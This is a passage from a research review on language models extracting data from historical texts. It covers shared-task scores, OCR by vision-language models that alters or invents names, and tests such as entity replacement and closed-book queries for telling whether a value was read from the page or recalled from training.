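A system that always answered FALSE would score only 0.33, no matter how common FALSE was. The newspaper score averages "at" and "isAt" over German, English and French, using 638 pairs from 57 articles. A second test covered only "at" and used 480 pairs from French literature and works of history from 1542 to 1797.

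| System | Newspapers | Early modern French |
|---|---|---|
| Spinfo, run 1 (large open-weight model) | 0.748 | 0.691 |
| MaxFo-Ajie, run 1 (GPT-5.5) | 0.700 | 0.795 |
| MaxFo-Ajie, run 3 (GPT-5.5) | 0.654 | 0.816 |
| Awakened, run 3 (Claude Sonnet 4 with Wikidata) | 0.667 | 0.661 |
| Ministral baseline, 3 billion weights | 0.582 | 0.506 |
| Rule based on distance between names | 0.473 | 0.376 |
| Random labels | 0.405 | 0.363 |

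The best systems scored well above the small baseline model. The distance rule did poorly, which shows that a person's name appearing near a place name is poor evidence that the person was there. The best score was higher on the early modern texts (0.816) than on the newspapers (0.748), but this does not show that sixteenth-century French is easier, because the two columns measure different relations and random guessing should yield about 0.33 on the early modern texts and 0.42 on the newspapers.

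A fairer comparison holds the system, language and relation constant. For the "at" relation in French, Spinfo's first run scored almost the same on newspapers (0.679) as on the early modern texts (0.691).

PROBABLE was often the hardest label. In the German newspapers, Spinfo's first run recognised 95% of the FALSE pairs but only 22 of the 38 PROBABLE ones, and the baseline recognised 7. When Opitz and colleagues merged PROBABLE with TRUE, the best newspaper score rose from 0.748 to 0.842. Part of that rise is automatic, because the expected score for random guessing rises to 0.50 when there are two labels instead of three. Still, the systems were clearly better at recognising that a text supports a connection than at judging how strongly it does.

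People and models may also distinguish PROBABLE from TRUE differently. The organisers had GPT-4.1 label most of the training articles, and it marked 26% of the pairs PROBABLE and 14% TRUE. People labelled a smaller set of training articles and marked 10% of the pairs PROBABLE and 35% TRUE. The mix of articles may account for some of the difference. But if annotators often treated cases like Watson's as TRUE, a model that applied the written definition more literally would mark more pairs PROBABLE and fewer TRUE, as GPT-4.1 did.

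The early modern test raises a further doubt, because it includes François Rabelais's *Gargantua and Pantagruel*. Models were probably trained on these famous novels, along with summaries and commentary, so a system could answer some questions without using the passage. The organisers describe no check for this, such as changing the names or asking the questions without the passage. The score of 0.816 may therefore reflect both extraction from the passage and recall of training data, in unknown proportions.

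Remembering a text would not always help a model. In one excerpt, the giant Gargantua is travelling to Paris and has just passed Orléans. The right label for Gargantua and Paris is FALSE, since he has not arrived, but he does arrive later in the novel. A model that remembered the story might therefore answer TRUE. Of the predictions, 16% were TRUE and another 27% were PROBABLE. Opitz and colleagues suspect that the systems mistook travel towards a city for presence in it. That would produce the same errors, and the published results do not show which explanation is correct.

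### Two policies for the record

An archive can defend recording only what the text states, in the text's own wording, and entering null for everything else. *Mining Patterns from Secondary Sources* (2026) comes close to this in a study of 327 Danish drainage projects, which a modern historian had described in separate short documents. The schema required either a value or an explicit null in each field. When the model and a rule-based program each classified who had started the projects, they agreed in 85% of cases. This figure does not show which was right in the other 15%, or whether the nulls were correct. A program had also translated the documents from Danish, so the model did not work from the original wording.

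The alternative is to allow inference and normalisation, provided the record keeps the original wording and marks every addition. The table shows both policies applied to examples from this section.

| Source text | Only what the text states | With marked additions |
|---|---|---|
| "A. C. MATTEE.SON" | A. C. MATTEE.SON | A. C. Matteson (corrected) |
| "the 4th inst.", in a notice of 14 June 1870 | 4th inst. | 4 June 1870 (calculated) |
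| "Philippopoli" | Philippopoli | Plovdiv (modern name, from outside the text) |
| Ramsey wins a judgment in Tennessee | null for his whereabouts | Tennessee (probable) |
| Scarlett is clerk for Putnam County | null for his town | Cookeville (probable, from outside the text) |

With the strict policy, anyone can check a value by finding it on the page, and later historians can draw their own conclusions. But the resulting record is hard to use. The 20 spellings of "Assunção" would remain 20 separate entries, and the colonel's visit to Clear Pond might be left out because the article reports only his speech.

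Normalisation makes the record searchable, but it can destroy evidence. If a model changed a schoolmaster's uncommon surname, Pelling, to the more familiar Pilling, a search of the index for his real name would not find him. The error could easily go unnoticed because Pilling would look more plausible than Pelling.

Olival and colleagues combine the two approaches. They updated the spelling of the parish reports by hand but kept the old vocabulary, punctuation and other variation in the language. They are strict about facts and regard a model's ability to produce fluent but invented statements as a serious risk for historians.

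Hiltmann and colleagues are far more willing to use a model's background knowledge. Their best example is "Borstells Lesezirkel" in the Berlin guidebook. The human annotators labelled "Borstells" as a person, but GPT-4o labelled the whole phrase as an organisation. The researchers looked it up and found that it was a commercial lending library, so GPT-4o's label was correct.

In that case outside knowledge helped interpret words on the page, and the name remained as printed. Adding the library's address or founder would go beyond the text, and would be unsafe even in a record that allowed additions, because some of GPT-4o's answers were inaccurate when the researchers asked it about the library directly. Outside knowledge can also cause misinterpretation, as it did when Zhan and colleagues' model gave "Permian" the wrong type.

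For most archives, marked additions seem the better choice. A user who wants the strict record can ignore the marked values, but anyone given only the strict record must redo all the interpretation. This depends on the marks being reliable. Systems' trouble with PROBABLE is a reason not to rely on a model's own labels to decide which values need checking.

### Biographies from outside the document

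Some HIPE-2026 teams gave their systems information from Wikidata. Awakened supplied Claude Sonnet 4 with facts about the people and places, and used birth and death dates to rule out impossible answers. Hansel&Gretel had a reasoning model look up Wikidata entries as it worked. The two teams' best newspaper scores were 0.667 and 0.622 respectively, behind three teams whose descriptions mention no such source. Opitz and colleagues do not compare the same system with and without Wikidata, so it is unknown whether Wikidata raised or lowered the scores, or by how much.

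Knowledge from outside the text could well improve accuracy. Dates can rule out a namesake born too late to be the person mentioned, as in the filters for the music periodicals, and a biography can clarify an ambiguous phrase if it records that someone held an office in a particular town.

But the output is then no longer evidence of what the newspaper reported. Suppose an article mentions Dickens in one paragraph and Boston in another. Wikidata or a biography confirms that he visited the city, so the system answers TRUE. The answer is correct, but like "Portsmouth" it does not come from the source text. Using dates only to reject answers is safer, but it can still hide something of interest. If a newspaper mistakenly reported that a dead man had attended a dinner, a rule based on his date of death would remove the report.

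Wikidata would also add more journeys for famous people than for obscure ones, many of whom have no entry. Leaving it out would not exclude outside knowledge, because GPT-5.5 can supply Dickens's journeys from its training data without looking anything up. A team can log the Wikidata entries that its system consulted and later repeat the extraction without them, but it has no such log of what the model drew from its training data.

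## What happens when the model reads the historical page itself?

Most archives hold page images, which must be transcribed before data can be extracted from them. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, increasingly do the transcription. If such a model transcribes Josiah Pelling's surname as "Pilling", the extractor can copy the wrong name faithfully, and a check against the transcription will not reveal the error.

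### Recognising letters and generating text

A traditional recogniser such as Tesseract or Kraken processes the image of a line of text in narrow strips, from one end to the other. It estimates which letter of a fixed alphabet each strip shows, then merges repeats. Faded ink might turn "Pelling" into "Pclling", but the width of the line limits how much text the program can output.

A vision-language model converts the page image into numbers that a language model can process along with the instruction. It then generates the transcription token by token, as in extraction, except that the prompt includes the page image.

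After "Josiah", a surname is likely, and a common surname is more likely than a rare one. If the print is faint, these probabilities can determine which name the model writes. The model can also keep generating text when there is nothing left to read, for instance by adding another name to the end of a list.

Vision-language models and traditional recognisers differ in degree, because traditional recognisers also learn which letters tend to follow one another. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) examined the words that seven systems misread in printed Arabic books. The wrong reading was a real word, which a spelling checker can't catch, in 44.5% of cases for the five vision-language models, 34.3% for Tesseract and 21.9% for Kraken.

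*Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems trained on the same lines of eighteenth-century print. TrOCR, a model built for text recognition, had a character error rate of 1.05% on new English pages, and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL had 0.60%. TrOCR tended to stay close to the letter shapes, as when it read "summoned" as "summened", although it also wrote "incapable" for "inequality". Some of Qwen's errors changed the meaning with nothing in the output to show it, such as "merely enforced" for "rigorously enforced" and "Gentleman of the Britains" for "Groans of the Britains".

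The second example suggests that the error came from an expectation about language rather than a recalled fact. The "Groans of the Britons" is the traditional name of a fifth-century appeal to Rome, so a model that drew on that fact would have got the word right. Qwen instead produced a more common word with the same first letter.

Expectations about a period can also mislead a model. Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, tested 12 models on 1,029 pages from Russian books of 1750 to 1800. Nobody had published transcriptions of these pages, so the models can't have memorised them. In 59% of the files, GPT-4o inserted letters that Russian printers had already abandoned, often in particular positions, such as an omega in prepositions and prefixes. The basic prompt may have contributed, because it asked the model to preserve "Old Russian orthography", which could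 suggest a much earlier text.

### Records of the Uruguayan dictatorship

The Berrutti Archive contains more than three million microfilmed pages, most of them from the Uruguayan military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 systems on 175 page images that the country's human rights institution had cleared for release. The archive is sensitive, so the study used only models that run on local computers, and its results don't cover the large commercial models.

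Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, had the lowest median character error rate, 1.72%. Half of its pages were almost perfect, but a few failed badly and raised its mean to 11.17%. Some models skipped large parts of a page or got stuck repeating the same tokens, often after a long row of dots. The traditional recogniser DocTR had a slightly lower mean than Qwen in reasoning mode, 10.23%, but a higher median, 5.74%.

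The gap between mean and median reflects these failed pages. It does not reveal changed names, which Gardella and colleagues looked for by reading the transcriptions. In mostly legible passages, they found people's names replaced by other people's names, and countries by other countries, in sentences that remained fluent. Some models also added names to lists, even where the print was clear. This archive serves human rights investigations, in which an added name could connect an uninvolved person with a police file.

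Models also produced text for areas where nothing was readable. The prompt included the instruction "Do not invent missing text" and another to write "ilegible" in brackets instead, which would serve as a null value. Most of the models shown wrote plausible words anyway. Different models produced different words for the same area, so they were probably not recovering faint traces of the original.

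Models also corrected spelling inconsistently. Qwen in reasoning mode changed "avejas" (bees) to the standard "abejas" but left "permamentes" unchanged. A historian therefore can't treat the result as either the original spelling or a modernised one.

Gardella and colleagues give examples of these failures but don't count them, so their study can't show how common they are. *CHURRO* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a count for a much smaller and older model, Qwen 2.5 VL with three billion weights, which produced major invented text in 36% of 50 transcriptions. Given an eighteenth-century Dutch letter that it could not read, the model wrote text such as "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter").

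Semnani and colleagues then trained the model on about 97,000 historical pages and found no major inventions in 50 transcriptions. Fifty are too few to rule out a rate of a few per cent, but the improvement is large. Small errors remained, often in proper names, such as "Süss" for "Suso".

### One surname in 2,000 characters

The character error rate gives every character the same weight:

Character error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted characters) / characters in the correct text

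Suppose a page of 2,000 characters contains 20 burial notices like Pelling's. Here are four possible transcriptions, each correct apart from the errors described.

| Errors | Characters changed | Character error rate | Name in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 misread letters in ordinary words, such as "schoolmafter" | 20 | 1.00% | Josiah Pelling |
| "Pilling" for "Pelling" | 1 | 0.05% | Josiah Pilling |
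| "Collins" for "Pelling" | 3 | 0.15% | Josiah Collins |
| An added line, "Thomas Pelling" | 15, with the line break | 0.75% | Josiah Pelling, plus a man who is not on the page |

The transcription with the highest error rate is the only one that gets all the names right. A reader can easily correct "schoolmafter", but nothing about "Josiah Collins" looks wrong, and an extractor that works from the transcription cannot recover the real name.

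Scoring names separately exposes part of the problem, since one wrong surname among 20 is a 5% error. Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues (2026) did this for the same 175 Uruguayan pages in *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription*. They marked 5,209 names, dates and identifiers and checked whether each appeared exactly in the transcription. The table adds the median error rates from the earlier study.

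| System | Median character error rate | All marked items found exactly | People's names found exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 | 2.01% | 85.4% | 84.9% |
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | 1.72% | 68.0% | 59.1% |
| Surya | 4.00% | 67.2% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 3.27% | 59.4% | 41.1% |
| DocTR | 5.74% | 59.0% | 53.0% |
| Tesseract | 11.86% | 49.4% | 44.3% |

Reasoning mode gave Qwen a slightly better median error rate but lost many more names. A name counts as lost whether the model changed it or skipped that part of the page, and Mariño and colleagues don't separate the two, so the 41% loss doesn't mean that the model replaced that many people with others. One document has 375 marked items, so a few failed pages with long lists could account for much of the difference.

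Mariño and colleagues also repeated the count while allowing a few wrong characters in each item. With two allowed, DocTR rose from thirteenth place to fourth, because many of its misses involved only an accent or the letter ñ. That tolerance is fair to DocTR, but it would also accept "Pilling" for "Pelling". Since the measure counts only items that belong on the page, the transcription with the added Thomas Pelling would get full marks. They acknowledge that the measure doesn't penalise invented names.

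### Altered letters in Greek and Arabic

On a damaged page, it is hard to tell whether a model didn't use the print or couldn't read it. Karamolegkou and colleagues avoided this problem by altering Greek and Arabic texts and producing clean page images of the altered versions. In one test they shuffled the words of each sentence, and in another they mixed up the letters. The correct transcription was the altered text, even where it made no sense.

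The table gives the change in character error rate, in percentage points, from the normal text to the most heavily altered one. Each range runs from the least to the most affected system.

| Alteration | Five vision-language models | Tesseract and Kraken |
|---|---|---|
| Word order, Greek | +0.17 to +0.62 | −0.01 to +0.05 |
| Word order, Arabic | 0.00 to +1.65 | −0.38 to 0.00 |
| Letters, Greek | +12.61 to +42.45 | +2.79 to +6.05 |
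| Letters, Arabic | +10.55 to +26.24 | +2.53 to +5.65 |

Shuffling the words made little difference, so the models seem to rely more on familiar spellings than on the sense of a sentence. They could therefore misread an unusual surname even in an ordinary notice. However, the error rate alone doesn't show whether a model did badly because it turned nonsense into real words or because unfamiliar strings of letters were harder to read.

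On real scans, the type of system did not reliably predict accuracy. In Arabic, Kraken, which had been trained on similar books, had a median error rate of 3.1%, compared with 10.5% for the best vision-language model and 24.6% for Tesseract. In Greek, Kraken and the vision-language model LightOnOCR tied at 4.1%.

To find out how much a wrong word owed to the image, Karamolegkou and colleagues ran three models again on their own transcriptions of the scans, this time without the image. They then compared the probability of each token in the two runs:

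Image gain = log P(token with the image) − log P(token without the image)

Suppose a model gives "Pilling" a probability of 0.60 with the page and 0.50 without it. The gain is only 0.18, so the model might well have written that name without seeing the page. If the probability without the page were 0.001, the gain would be 6.4, and the page would have led the model to the name, even though the name is wrong.

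When olmOCR replaced a Greek word with a different one, the median gain was 0.17, meaning that the image made the wrong token only about 1.2 times as likely. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the median was 1.97, meaning that the image made the wrong token about seven times as likely. Qwen apparently misread something on the page, while olmOCR relied mostly on expectation. In Arabic, wrong words had a lower median gain than minor letter confusions in all three models, but Karamolegkou and colleagues report this only as a description, not as an established effect.

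A low gain alone doesn't show that a word is wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B's correct Greek tokens had a median gain of 0.45, lower than the median for its wrong words, because much of any text is predictable.

Karamolegkou and colleagues also tried several remedies that need no further training. One blocks every token that doesn't belong to the script. Two others compare the model's scores for the real image with its scores for a noisy image or no image, and favour tokens that depend on the real image. In another, a language model corrects the finished transcription without seeing the page. The table shows the change in median character error rate in percentage points, where negative numbers are improvements.

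| Remedy | Greek, Qwen3-VL-2B | Greek, Qwen3-VL-8B | Arabic, Qwen3-VL-2B | Arabic, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block other scripts | +74.7 | +62.1 | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| Compare with a noisy image | +0.25 | +0.13 | −2.95 | −0.50 |
| Compare with no image | −1.06 | −1.73 | +7.76 | +2.91 |
| Correct the text alone | −0.28 | −0.02 | +0.87 | +2.38 |

Blocking other scripts probably failed in Greek partly because it left the smaller Qwen model with only 769 usable tokens, compared with 4,197 in Arabic. The shortage of tokens can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-OCR kept 3,426 Arabic tokens and its error still rose by 79.2 points.

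The comparison with no image penalises every token that the model would expect without the image, including words that are on the page. This could explain why the comparison sometimes makes results worse, but not why it helped in Greek and hurt in Arabic. The script may not be the cause of that difference, because the models received whole pages in Greek and single lines in Arabic.

A weakness of text-only correction is that it replaces one model's predictions with another's. It made Kraken's Arabic transcriptions, which had been the most accurate, 4.5 points worse.

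### How often models restore scrambled words

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) measured how often models change an altered word back to the original. Their benchmark, FaithC4, consists of 1,455 pages of modern web text in English, Chinese and Korean. In one version of the English pages, they scrambled the inner letters of about 7% of the words. If "standard" became "sdanartd", for example, a faithful transcription would keep "sdanartd".

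The last column of the table multiplies the other two to estimate how many of all the scrambled words each system restored.

| System | Scrambled words misread | Share of those errors that restored the original | Scrambled words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27.35% | 0.8% |
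| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.33% | 1.2% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.63% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.37% | 4.8% |

Lee and colleagues sometimes describe the middle percentages as shares of all scrambled words, but olmOCR misread fewer than 5% of those words, so it can't have restored 58.63% of them. On a typical page with 44 scrambled words, it would have restored about one.

The differences between models are still large. Gemini-3-Flash restored none of the words, and its overall word error rate rose by only 0.13 percentage points on the scrambled pages, compared with 0.17 for Tesseract. A vision-language model can therefore transcribe improbable text faithfully, at least when the print is clean and modern.

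A separate test suggests that restoration can be more common in other circumstances. Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B what it was. The model restored 4.9% of the scrambled words and got 30.8% wrong in total, far more than the 3.95% it misread in full transcriptions. Lee and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the different task may be part of the reason.

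In this test, the model restored 18 of the 208 scrambled words with four to six letters, 2 of the 63 with seven, and none of the 138 longer ones. It gave the scrambled words more attention than the normal versions in most of the layers measured, so it did not overlook them. But 19 of the 20 restored words were in the quarter whose scrambling had changed the model's internal state the least. If the same holds for names, the model would be especially likely to replace a short surname with a familiar one that differs by one letter.

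Scrambling also seemed to cause errors elsewhere on the page. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.40% of words on the original pages and 2.93% of the untouched words on the scrambled pages. The comparison depends on matching each word in the output to the right word on the page, so some errors may have been assigned to a neighbouring word. If the effect is real, a few odd spellings could make a model less reliable on the ordinary text around them.

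When Lee and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-4B not to correct anything, scrambling raised its word error rate by 1.07 points instead of 2.04. The instruction also raised the error rate on normal pages from 0.29% to 0.66%.

In the single-word test, Qwen3-VL-4B did not restore any words when random letters replaced the original ones, presumably because no familiar word was close enough. Random strings can still lead to errors, which matters for archives full of file and identity numbers. On 150 real business documents, Qwen3-VL-4B reached an F1 of only 35% at finding ten-character product codes in the page images, while Qwen3.5-4B reached 94%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 96% by extracting the codes from DocTR's transcriptions, but because a separate model did the extraction, the comparison doesn't measure reading alone.

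## How can one tell whether a value was read or remembered?

An extractor that returns the right date of death for Dickens may have read it in the document or remembered it from training, and the output looks the same either way. To find out which, a tester has to change the input and run the extractor again. The tester can swap or hide the names in the document, withhold the document, or use documents about things the model can't have learned in training.

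### Swapping names

In entity replacement, the tester swaps a name for another of the same kind wherever it appears in the text, then updates the answer key to match. For example, if an obituary gives Dickens's birthplace as Portsmouth, the tester might change "Portsmouth" to "Ipswich". An extractor that then returns "Ipswich" has followed the text, while one that returns "Portsmouth" has almost certainly used memorised knowledge, since the word is no longer there. A null or a third town is an error, but its cause is unclear.

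Changing only the birthplace in a text about Dickens can expose leakage directly, because the text then conflicts with what the model learned in training, while his name can still prompt the model to return "Portsmouth". If his name changes too, the model loses that cue and is unlikely to return "Portsmouth", even if it relied on memory before. Changing every name therefore mainly shows how much familiar names help.

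Two results from 2023 seemed to disagree about how much extraction depends on names. One came from *Document-Level In-Context Few-Shot Relation Extraction via Pre-Trained Language Models* (Ozyurt, Feuerriegel and Zhang, 2023), which tested language models on CONLL04, a set of annotated sentences. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, the models had to extract relations such as who works for whom and where people live. Replacing all the names lowered F1 only from 72.94 to 70.47 with GPT-JT, a model with about six billion weights, and from 80.19 to 79.65 with GPT-3.5. Ozyurt and colleagues concluded that the models were extracting relations from the text rather than retrieving facts from memory.

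In *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of people and organisations in TACRED, a larger collection. They report that the F1 of two leading supervised models, LUKE and IRE, fell by 30 to 50%, with LUKE dropping from 72.7 to 45.0.

Training explains part of the contrast. LUKE and IRE had learned the task from TACRED's training sentences, and only 420 different names serve as subjects in TACRED's 15,509 test sentences. A model can learn from such data that a certain name usually goes with a certain relation. When Wang and colleagues masked everything except the names, LUKE still predicted the right relation for more than 70% of the sentences. GPT-JT had no such training on CONLL04, and the names in its worked examples had also been replaced.

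The two teams also replaced names differently. Wang and colleagues kept replacing the names in every sentence that the model still got right, up to 200 times. With 200 tries, a model that failed on one random name in a hundred would fail on about 87% of the sentences (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The result therefore shows how often repeated replacement can find a name that causes an error, and a single replacement would cause far fewer errors.

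In *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials*, Nolano, Blum and colleagues (2024) used TACRED without this repeated search. When they replaced both names with others that fit the same roles, such as the painter Leonardo da Vinci with Michelangelo, LUKE's F1 fell only from 72.0 to 64.9. With names of the wrong type, as in "Stratolaunch painted the Berlin Wall", it fell to 31.7. The average loss across all models and replacements was 48.5%, and the models often defaulted to "no relation".

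None of the TACRED results measures leakage directly. The models chose a relation from a fixed list, and replacing the names did not change the right choice, so the models had no original value to return. Their errors show only that the original names had helped.

The small overall change on CONLL04 also combines larger changes in opposite directions. With GPT-JT, F1 for where people live rose from 64.80 to 76.68, while F1 for where places are located fell from 62.96 to 51.53. The fall could mean that memory had been helping, since models learn a lot of geography in training, but it could also reflect the replacement names, which were labels such as "Entity62" that give no hint that something is a city. Similarly, in the phrase "Lt. Entity62 of the Entity22", nothing in the second label suggests an employer. Ozyurt and colleagues attribute the lower overall score partly to this missing information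 and partly to the model being less likely to generate labels it had never seen.

More natural invented names can also mislead a model in ways unrelated to memory of the original name. In an example from *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), models classified a person called "Adomite" as a substance, perhaps because the name resembles that of a mineral.

### Replacement tests on current models

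*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) ran a more careful version of this test on nine recent models. The researchers took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and made ten altered versions of each, with new names, numbers and dates. They used rules to keep the altered articles coherent, so that, for instance, events stayed in order and parts still added up to their totals. Some questions required calculation or inference, but others only required finding a stated value, which is close to extraction.

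The table covers questions of this simpler kind whose answers changed with the replacement. The design gives about 1,000 altered cases per model.

| Model | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Wrong answers on altered articles | Share of those that gave the original value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3.1 | 41 | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −5.0 | 60 | 1.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −7.8 | 78 | 1.0% |
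| OLMo-3 7B Think | −9.3 | 123 | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.9 | 39 | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell for all nine models, and the drop was statistically significant for six. But at most about one answer in 1,000 gave the original value. On questions that required reasoning, the original value made up between 1.0% and 3.2% of the wrong answers. Familiar names clearly helped the models, but attributing the whole drop to leakage would greatly overstate how much leakage there was.

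These low rates don't rule out leakage in ordinary extraction, because a fully altered article contains few cues to the original facts. When Tighidet and colleagues varied the proportion of names and numbers they replaced, accuracy was lowest at around half and partly recovered as they replaced more. They attribute the dip to conflicts between the altered text and what the models had learned about the remaining names. But they report the share of original values only for fully altered articles, so it is unclear how often the models returned the original value when familiar names remained.

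The benchmark also includes questions that the article can't answer, which are like a birthplace field that should be left blank. If models often filled such gaps from memory, they should have declined to answer more often when the subject was fictitious. Tighidet and colleagues saw a hint of this, but the differences were mostly insignificant and went in both directions.

### Asking without the document

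In a closed-book query, the tester asks for the birthplace without supplying the document, giving the model only the person's name, any detail needed to tell namesakes apart, and the option to answer "unknown". If the model can't give the birthplace, recall becomes a less likely explanation for the extracted value. It remains possible, because a passage can bring out facts that a direct question doesn't, as Calderon and colleagues found. If the model does give the birthplace, it can recall the fact without the document, but it may still have read the extracted value there.

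Finance researchers have tried to bridge the gap between knowing a fact and using it. They test language models by having them forecast share prices from old news, but a model may already know what happened next. They call this problem look-ahead bias. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, a paper first drafted in December 2025, give Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name, its stock-market symbol and a date. They then ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and the researchers read the probability of each word before it writes one:

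Recall measure = P(up) + P(down)

The measure is near 1 when the model commits to a direction and near 0 when it abstains. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by about 318% the next day. Given only the company and the date of the rise, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. The model's training data end in December 2023, and the measure stayed below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries about dates in 2024.

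The measure captures how willing the model is to answer, not whether it knows the answer. A model that confidently guessed "up" for every date would score 1. Gao and colleagues therefore checked whether the model's leaning towards "up" or "down" matched what the shares did, and found a weak relationship. A one-standard-deviation increase in the leaning went with a return 0.127 percentage points higher, only about 3% of the standard deviation of returns. The measure was at least 0.95 on roughly 23% of the dates up to 2023, so many of these confident answers must have been wrong.

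To find out whether memory affects the forecasts, the researchers also had the model read a headline and judge whether it was good, bad or neutral for the share price. They then fitted an equation of this form, with adjustments for company and date:

Return = a × forecast + b × recall + c × (forecast × recall)

If c is positive, the forecasts are more informative on the days that the model seems to remember. For 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, c was positive. Moving the forecast up one step, such as from neutral to good, was associated with a return 0.14 percentage points higher when the recall measure was 0, and 0.30 points higher when it was 1.

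This is better evidence of use than a closed-book answer, but still indirect. Models are more likely to remember days with heavy news coverage, and headlines on those days may be more informative. Gao and colleagues point out that c was no longer significant in 2024, when the outcomes couldn't have been in the model's training data. But the recall measure was almost zero throughout that year, which left too little variation to estimate c. The forecasts also did better in 2024, at 0.44 points per step compared with 0.21 before, so their quality varies for reasons unrelated to memory.

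An archive could make a similar comparison by checking whether extraction is more accurate for people whose details the model can recall. It would face the same problem, because well-known people may also have longer and clearer obituaries.

Another approach is to test whether the document was in the training data. Membership inference estimates this from how predictable the text is to the model. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested five such methods in *MemGuard-Alpha*, using financial prompts and seven models with up to seven billion weights. The scores mostly reflected differences between the models, which at first made the methods seem to work very well. After the researchers corrected for this, the methods scored between 0.487 and 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Even a perfect method would show only that the text was in the training data, not that the model answered from memory.

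### A hundred obituaries

This constructed example combines replacement with a closed-book query. An archive has 100 obituaries of well-documented people, each of which states a birthplace. The extractor gets 90 birthplaces right. The tester then replaces each birthplace with another town but keeps the person's name, and the extractor gives the new town for 70 of them. Of the 30 errors, 15 give the original birthplace. Without any document, the model can name the real birthplace of 40 of these people.

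| Result | Obituaries | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Right as written | 90 | The model read the birthplace or remembered it |
| Right after replacement | 70 | The model followed the altered text |
| Original birthplace returned after replacement | 15 | Memorised knowledge entered the output |
| Any other error after replacement | 15 | The cause is unknown |
| Right without the document | 40 | The model knows the birthplace but may not have used it |

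Only the 15 original birthplaces are direct evidence of leakage, because the altered obituaries no longer contain these towns. One or two could be lucky guesses, especially if the town is London, but 15 would be hard to explain that way.

The fall from 90 to 70 is the net change in correct answers, so the leakage rate isn't necessarily 20%. The extractor had already made ten errors, some of which probably recur among the 30. A correct answer can also turn into an error for reasons other than memory. For example, some errors might come from a new town that doesn't fit the rest of the obituary.

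The 40 closed-book answers don't show leakage either. When given the original obituaries, the extractor must have got at least 30 of the same birthplaces right (40 + 90 − 100), but it could have read them all there. The closed-book answers are more useful for interpreting the 15 cases where the model overrode the text. If all 15 involve people whose birthplaces it knows, it overrode the text for 37.5% of those 40 people, and the overall rate of 15% would understate the risk for famous people.

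Even so, one can't tell from the 15 how often the model used its memory on the original obituaries. When the text and memory agree, the output doesn't show which one the model used. The replacement also creates a conflict between the two, which may change how the model behaves.

A field whose value is missing from the text needs a different test, because there is nothing to replace. For example, the tester can delete the birthplace from Dickens's obituary. If the extractor still returns "Portsmouth", and nothing else in the text implies it, the value is leakage. Replacing Dickens's name with Pelling's in the same obituary would then show whether Dickens's name was the cue.

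### Hiding names

Anonymisation removes names instead of swapping them, usually by putting a placeholder such as "PERSON_1" in their place. This is meant to leave the model with no cue for recall. If the results get worse, memory may have been helping, but the drop alone does not prove it.

In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini read transcripts of earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors, and estimate the risk that a company's credit rating would be lowered within a year. The 2,488 transcripts in their main sample postdate the model's training data, so the model couldn't have remembered the outcomes.

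With the original transcripts, a one-standard-deviation increase in the estimated risk was associated with a 6.1-point higher probability of a downgrade. This fell to 4.7 points when a name-finding program replaced names with placeholders, and to 4.9 when a language model masked the names and rephrased the text where necessary. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to missing information, not to the removal of look-ahead bias. The estimates were also no better for transcripts from the year before the training cutoff, where memory could have helped.

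For example, an announcement of 10,000 layoffs is probably bad news at a struggling retailer but may be a sign of discipline at a profitable technology company. Without the name and the number, the two announcements look the same. In a more detailed analysis, almost 60% of the loss came from passages that the model cited in both versions but judged differently once the names were hidden.

The conclusion about forecasting doesn't fully apply to extraction. A model may have learned in training that a retailer is struggling. A forecaster can legitimately use that background if it was known at the time, but an extractor that must keep to the transcript can't. Some of what counts as lost information in forecasting would therefore be leakage in extraction.

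More capable models may also lose more when names change. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), replacing names with pseudonyms lowered the average benchmark score of Qwen2.5-72B by 6.9 points and that of Teuken-7B, the weakest model, by 2.3. The larger model may depend more on information about the names learned in training, or its score may have fallen further because it started higher.

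An output that stays the same is just as hard to interpret, because a model can often work out who a text is about from other clues. GPT-4o mini still named the company in 66.88% of the transcripts with placeholders, but in only 9.04% of those that the language model had masked. In *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, Greve and Sablica (2025) tried to disrupt the remaining clues. They removed the names of companies and executives from earnings-call passages, then exchanged mentions of other organisations and products between similar passages from different companies. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the company in 93.4% of the affected passages before the exchange and 60.2% afterwards. GPT-4o fell from 88.8% to 56.4%.

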